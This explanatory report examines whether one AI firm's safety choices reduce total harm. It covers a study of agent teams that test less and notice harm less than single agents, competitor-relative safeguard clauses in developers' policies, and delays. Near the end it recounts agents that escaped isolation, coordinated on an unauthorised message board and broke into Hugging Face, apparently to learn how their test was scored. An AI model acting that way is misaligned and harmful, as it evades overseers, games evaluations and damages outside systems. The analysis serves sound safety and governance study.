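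The teams generally chose less safety than single agents. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the team's program caught 59 percentage points fewer of the sepsis cases than the single agent's program. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6, and 1 to 5 points for two less capable models. Capability did not predict the gap in a second task, a news recommender that had to balance getting views against limiting misinformation, where Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points.

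To find out why, Srinivasan and colleagues had another model read and label the agents' transcripts. Teams of nine Mythos Preview agents were less likely than a lone agent to test the finished program, even when a test by any one member counted. The teams also noticed harm less often and were less likely to try to fix it. Across all the models, these three behaviours statistically accounted for 84% of the safety gap in the sepsis task. In the recommender task, they consistently explained part of the gap for only one of the five models. The labelling model had to support every label with a quotation, but it knew how each run had ended, which might have biased its labels.

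The researchers also changed how the teams worked. The table shows the average effect on the share of sepsis cases caught, compared with an ordinary team.

| Arrangement | Gain in percentage points | Share explained by testing, noticing and fixing |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24 | 84% |
| Team with a group chat | 13 | 74% |
| Team with a written safety specification | 15 | 6% |
| Team with a named safety lead | 26 | 76% |
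| Team with both the specification and the lead | 32 | 62% |

The safety lead was one of the eight programmers, responsible for the whole system and allowed to change anyone's code. Telling every programmer that they were personally responsible for the whole system did not close the gap, and neither did having the agents review one another's work. The written specification seems to have worked differently, by making each agent more cautious in its own part. Combining the specification with a safety lead was the most reliable arrangement in both programming tasks, although it only partly closed the gap for Opus 4.6 in the recommender task.

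This is evidence that a deployer using teams of agents can change the harm to its own users through an easy organisational choice. It is weaker evidence about how separate firms behave, because the agents shared a goal, did not compete, and lost nothing by spending time on safety. Separate firms may still leave a similar gap when a customer's request passes from an agency's chatbot to a booking platform and then to a hotel's system, if each firm tests only its own part. These firms have no project manager to name a safety lead, but the booking platform could perhaps take on that role, since it can test how the parts work together and refuse to connect the ones that fail.

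## What has been observed when one firm changed its safety choices

The safety policies of several of the largest AI developers also contain a more careful version of the excuse that someone else would do the harm anyway. These companies reserve the right to relax their safeguards if a competitor's model is already just as dangerous. Most deployers depend on them as providers, and they also run their own chatbots and agents.

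*Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) examined these policies for the Centre for the Governance of AI, a London research organisation. By October 2025, thirteen organisations had published frameworks for managing severe risks from their models. At least six of them (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon) referred, explicitly or implicitly, to risk relative to competitors.

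### What the policies allow

Anthropic's first safety policy, in 2023, allowed it to loosen restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless rival being about to cause a global catastrophe. From October 2024, Anthropic could lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards, on the grounds that Anthropic would then add little to the risk. It promised that if it did so, it would acknowledge the overall level of risk and press the US government to regulate.

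OpenAI added a similar clause in April 2025, with more conditions. Before relaxing its safeguards, it must rigorously confirm that a rival has released such a model without comparable safeguards, and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

Meta's February 2025 framework counts a model as critical only if a given catastrophe would not occur without that particular model. If two companies each release a model that is good enough to enable an attack, the attack could be carried out with either one, so on a literal reading neither model is critical. Williams and colleagues find it unclear how Meta applies the test in practice.

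Google argues in its *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026) that some safeguards protect society only if all the relevant organisations provide similar protection. This is close to the weakest-link rule, and it fits model theft fairly well because a thief can target the least protected model. Suppose a thief has a 90% chance of stealing one of two equally capable models and an independent 50% chance of stealing the other. Making the second model completely secure lowers the chance that the thief steals at least one from 95% to 90%. If the first model did not exist, the same security would lower the chance of theft from 50% to zero.

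Google reasons in the same way about misuse by its own users. If similarly capable public models have few safeguards, it considers the risk added by releasing its own model "likely low". For models that could automate AI research, Google's criteria for protecting against theft include this comparison, but its release criteria do not.

### Whether loosening leaves the total unchanged

Williams and colleagues object to such clauses on the grounds that scaling back safeguards leaves total risk unchanged only under conditions that often fail, and that a company can rarely tell whether those conditions hold. They accept that scaling back can seem reasonable when anyone can get the same dangerous help from another company's model. Safeguards take time and money, and the money may then do more good elsewhere. A developer that keeps paying for them may also lose ground to one that doesn't.

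For one firm's safeguards to have no effect on deliberate misuse, the people its model refuses must know about a laxer model and be able to switch to it easily. If safeguards blocked 90 harmful requests and a rival's model then fulfilled 80% of them, the safeguards would still have stopped 18. Williams and colleagues doubt that people always know about a laxer model and can easily switch to it. A further condition is that two unsafe models together are no more useful to an attacker than one, which they consider unlikely.

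For accidents, the argument fails more plainly, because the harm grows with the number of people exposed. Take two chatbots with ten million users each, and suppose that safeguards cut the number of users harmed by bad health advice from 5 in 100,000 to 1 in 100,000. (These numbers are invented.)

| Who keeps the safeguards | Users harmed |
|---|---|
| Both companies | 200 |
| Only one | 600 |
| Neither | 1,000 |

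The second company's safeguards protect 400 people from harm whether or not the first company has dropped its own. If a quarter of the second company's users left for the laxer chatbot, its safeguards would still protect 300. The calculation is the same as for the travel agency, but these companies are large enough for the effect to be visible.

The companies could fairly reply that their clauses concern severe or catastrophic harm, and that ordinary bad advice may fall outside them. But some catastrophic risks also add up across models. Williams and colleagues give the example of a model with a 1% chance of escaping its developer's control. A second such model roughly doubles the chance that at least one escapes, and the two might also make each other more dangerous.

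To use OpenAI's or Anthropic's clause honestly, a company has to judge a competitor's capabilities and safeguards from outside. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it had not yet determined whether even its own model had definitely passed the threshold for stronger protection. Competitors also keep some of their safeguards secret, and a company that would save money by finding them inadequate is not impartial. Companies sometimes test one another's models, as OpenAI and Anthropic have done, and such tests would make the judgement easier.

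### How standards could erode

Even accurate comparisons could lower standards across the industry. Williams and colleagues describe how this could happen suddenly, if one company abandons its safeguards and the others follow to stay competitive, or gradually, as many small relaxations accumulate.

OpenAI's promise to remain more protective than the offending rival sets a minimum level of safety in the sudden version, but that minimum can be very low. Suppose five companies each contribute one unit of risk, and one of them raises its contribution to ten. The total rises from 5 to 14. If the other four then relax to nine units each, they are all still safer than the offender, but the total rises to 46. OpenAI's separate condition that overall risk must not meaningfully increase should prevent this, but a lot depends on what "meaningfully" means, and none of the companies defines it.

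Risk can also build up gradually without any one company being clearly at fault. If six companies each relax their safeguards once a year, and each change raises total risk by a seemingly negligible 2%, total risk will be 81% higher after five years. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, distinguishes between judging a model by the risk it adds and judging it by a standard set at a fixed date. A fixed standard, such as the risk from models available in 2023, would reveal the accumulated rise, but a comparison with what competitors currently sell would not, because they have relaxed their safeguards too.

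Relaxing a safeguard could also be legally risky. A company that once had the safeguard in place can hardly claim later that it couldn't have foreseen the danger. Showing that competitors would have caused the harm anyway might not help either. Williams and colleagues give the analogy of a worker exposed to asbestos at five mines, where exposure at any two would have caused the disease. No single mine's precautions would have saved the worker, yet courts in some places would hold every mine liable.

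### From lowering safeguards to raising them

Anthropic dropped its clause in February 2026, when it rewrote the whole policy. The current text, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), rests on a broader version of the same argument. Anthropic reasons that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. It adds that this has not happened yet. The policies are therefore evidence of what companies think they would do, and there is no outcome to measure.

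The policy now separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. The first group includes keeping its current protections against misuse for chemical and biological weapons. The second includes security strong enough to stop theft by leading states. Anthropic also makes three promises that depend on what its competitors do.

| What Anthropic has evidence of | What it promises |
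|---|---|
| It has or will soon have a highly capable model, and no competitor will soon | Delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until its lead ends |
| Every competitor with such a model can make a strong argument for its safety | Match or exceed their overall risk reduction, and delay until it can |
| One competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

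The "highly capable" condition requires either a model that can replace Anthropic's entire research staff at a competitive cost or a dramatic acceleration in AI progress.

Williams and Freund (2026) point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic used to begin with strong future safeguards, which it could weaken if rivals had weak ones. It now begins with weaker commitments and strengthens them if rivals are careful or if it has a clear lead. The difference matters most when nobody knows what the rivals are doing, because that uncertainty used to be a reason to keep the safeguards and is now a reason not to add them. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in.

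The second promise is also fragile because it requires strong evidence about every relevant competitor. If there were four competitors and each independently had an 80% chance of meeting the standard, the chance that all four would meet it would be only about 41%.

Williams and Freund at first disliked the rewrite, particularly the loss of an implied commitment to pause if risks became unacceptable. They came to see it more favourably. They had already doubted that Anthropic would pause, and they thought the old clause gave it a reason to argue that its added risk was small even when it wasn't. Anthropic did not lower any existing safeguard, and it now publishes regular reports on the overall risk from its models. If an argument about rivals plays a major part in a decision to go ahead, the company's board and the trust that oversees its mission must both approve the report.

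Others have been more critical. Holden Karnofsky led the rewrite, and one commenter on his post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) called the move from an unconditional to a conditional policy a massive change. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* urged Anthropic to reverse the move.

OpenAI is also rewriting its framework, as it announced in August 2026. According to its *Path to Astra* (2026), the company was still applying the existing version on 1 September, when it classed its Astra model as the first to reach the critical level for cyberattacks.

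### Do other companies follow?

The best evidence that one company's safety choice can influence others is the spread of safety frameworks. Anthropic published the first in September 2023. Eleven other companies have since adopted similar ones, according to Williams and Freund, and many modelled theirs on Anthropic's. The frameworks also became a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. Once a voluntary practice becomes law, rivals can no longer gain by ignoring it, so this may well be the largest effect a single firm's safety choice has had.

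Anthropic's influence on other companies' safety frameworks is harder to determine. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised governments that they would publish such frameworks, and Meta, Microsoft and Amazon did so in February 2025. Given that promise, these three might have written something similar without Anthropic's example.

A company can also publish a framework and still be far from safe. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored the frameworks on how well they deal with risk. On risk governance, a company that combined the best features of all the frameworks would score 75%, but the median company scored 20%. Companies have evidently not copied the best of one another's commitments. The evaluation also found that some commitments had weakened over time without a clear justification. That was in December 2025, before Anthropic's rewrite,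 so commitments were already weakening before other companies could use the rewrite as an excuse, as Williams and Freund worried they would.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says that when recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He reports that those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice after a few candidates mention it, and that customers and journalists sometimes have the same effect.

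This account comes from an interested party and includes no figures. Zvi Mowshowitz, who quotes it in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), likes the mechanism but suspects that some candidates praise a practice mainly to fit in at Anthropic, which would give its rivals a false impression. His more serious complaint is that Anthropic sets its example while building some of the most advanced models, so it encourages others both to be more careful and to go faster.

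The mechanism would be much weaker for a small deployer, such as a travel agency. Rivals notice when Anthropic hires a researcher they wanted, but few of them would hear why someone chose to work at a travel agency.

### A delay without a promise from rivals

A recent decision by Anthropic is closer to an experiment. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the company postponed training its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Amodei said no safety incident prompted the delay. During it, the company moved staff to security work and found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

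Those repairs made Anthropic's own systems harder to attack, whatever OpenAI or Google did in the meantime. Anthropic delayed in order to improve security, so much of the delay's benefit is this reduction in risk, which competitors cannot undo.

Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help build later ones, to slow the process by which AI systems speed up their own improvement. Amodei recommended a wait of 60 to 90 days. If a new frontier model came out every 90 days, a 14-day wait would allow each one to be used for this work for 76 days before the next arrived, and a 60-day wait would allow 30. The gap between what Amodei recommends and what his company does alone resembles the gap in the theoretical models between a common rule and a single firm's best choice, although he also said that the waiting period may grow.

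The waiting period's effect on total risk depends on how rivals respond. In Gan's model, they might slow down too or speed up. Amodei announced the waiting period on 30 November 2026, too recently to know which they will do.

### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, AI agents running on an unreleased model broke into Hugging Face while OpenAI was testing their hacking skills. The break-in shows that one organisation's safeguards can directly affect another.

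In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the independent evaluator METR found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. Their main motive seems to have been to learn how the test was scored.

If OpenAI had contained its agents, it would have prevented all of this particular harm. No customers would have moved to a less careful rival, and no other laboratory would have become more likely to attack Hugging Face.

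The damage depended on how capable the agents were, how many there were, and whether they could reach outside systems, not on OpenAI's market share. OpenAI is one of the largest AI developers, and no travel agency could have run a model that OpenAI had not released. But a small deployer can rent capable agents in large numbers, so it could endanger outsiders in a similar way, though the provider's safeguards would make this harder.

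The episode is also evidence against assuming that agents fail independently. In the earlier booking network, where failures were independent, more than 100 failures among 1,000 agents was almost impossible. At OpenAI, more than half of the agents joined the attack after communicating through a channel that the company did not know it needed to close. One firm with many copies of the same agent can therefore cross a threshold by itself that would almost never be crossed if failures were independent.

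OpenAI greatly expanded its safety measures after the Hugging Face incident. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* (2026) reports that it paused some work involving agents that could run code or reach the internet, and introduced stricter isolation and continuous security testing. Its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, was still on hold in mid-August. A new monitoring system is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying behaviour. Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the monitoring adds about 20% to the computing required. By November, OpenAI was reporting in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that its stricter requirements slowed down releases.

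We cannot attribute OpenAI's changes to the break-in alone. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI named two developments that had shown the growing risk, the break-in and early evidence that Astra might reach the critical level for cyberattacks. The two came within weeks of each other, so there is no way to tell how much OpenAI would have changed after either one alone.

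OpenAI's new safeguards also did not protect anyone from other companies' agents. After OpenAI disclosed the break-in, Anthropic announced that its own models had also breached real systems during testing (The Free Press Journal, *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, 2026).

The order of events suggests, but doesn't prove, that OpenAI's disclosure may have led Anthropic to look for similar breaches or made it easier to admit to them. If it did, one company's openness helped uncover a danger at another. A small deployer could have this kind of influence more easily than it could move a market price, since an honest report of a fault in a shared model is useful to every other firm that has built on it.

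### Customers who can go elsewhere

These cases all involve very large companies, and none of them shows what happens when a firm turns customers away. Character.AI, whose app lets people talk to invented characters, did so in 2025, announcing in October that it would end open-ended chat for users under 18 by late November. The company can count the conversations that stopped, but it cannot tell from its records how many of those teenagers moved to other chatbots. The effect on total harm depends on that number. If the other chatbots were twice as harmful, total harm would fall only if fewer than half of the conversations moved to them.

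In *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013) analysed 28 million vehicle emissions tests at more than 11,000 privately owned inspection stations in New York State. A driver whose car pollutes too much would usually prefer a station that passes it anyway. Stations with more competitors nearby passed cars at considerably higher rates and were more likely to lose the customers whose cars they failed.

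In this real market of small firms, a strict station loses business, and it loses more when customers have more alternatives. The state restricts what stations can charge, so a strict station cannot keep its customers by cutting its price. Dewatripont and Tirole's theory predicts that competition will worsen conduct in that situation. However, the study compares stations with more and fewer rivals and does not measure how much total pollution falls when one station becomes stricter. It may fall very little if drivers can get the same car passed at a nearby station without repairing it.

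The result applies best to AI services whose users want something that harms someone else. An image generator that refuses to make fake nude pictures of real people will lose the users who want them, and some of those users will find a laxer service. The result applies poorly to the travel agency, whose customers don't want wrong answers about cancellation terms and have no reason to leave a careful agency unless it raises its prices to cover the cost of that care.
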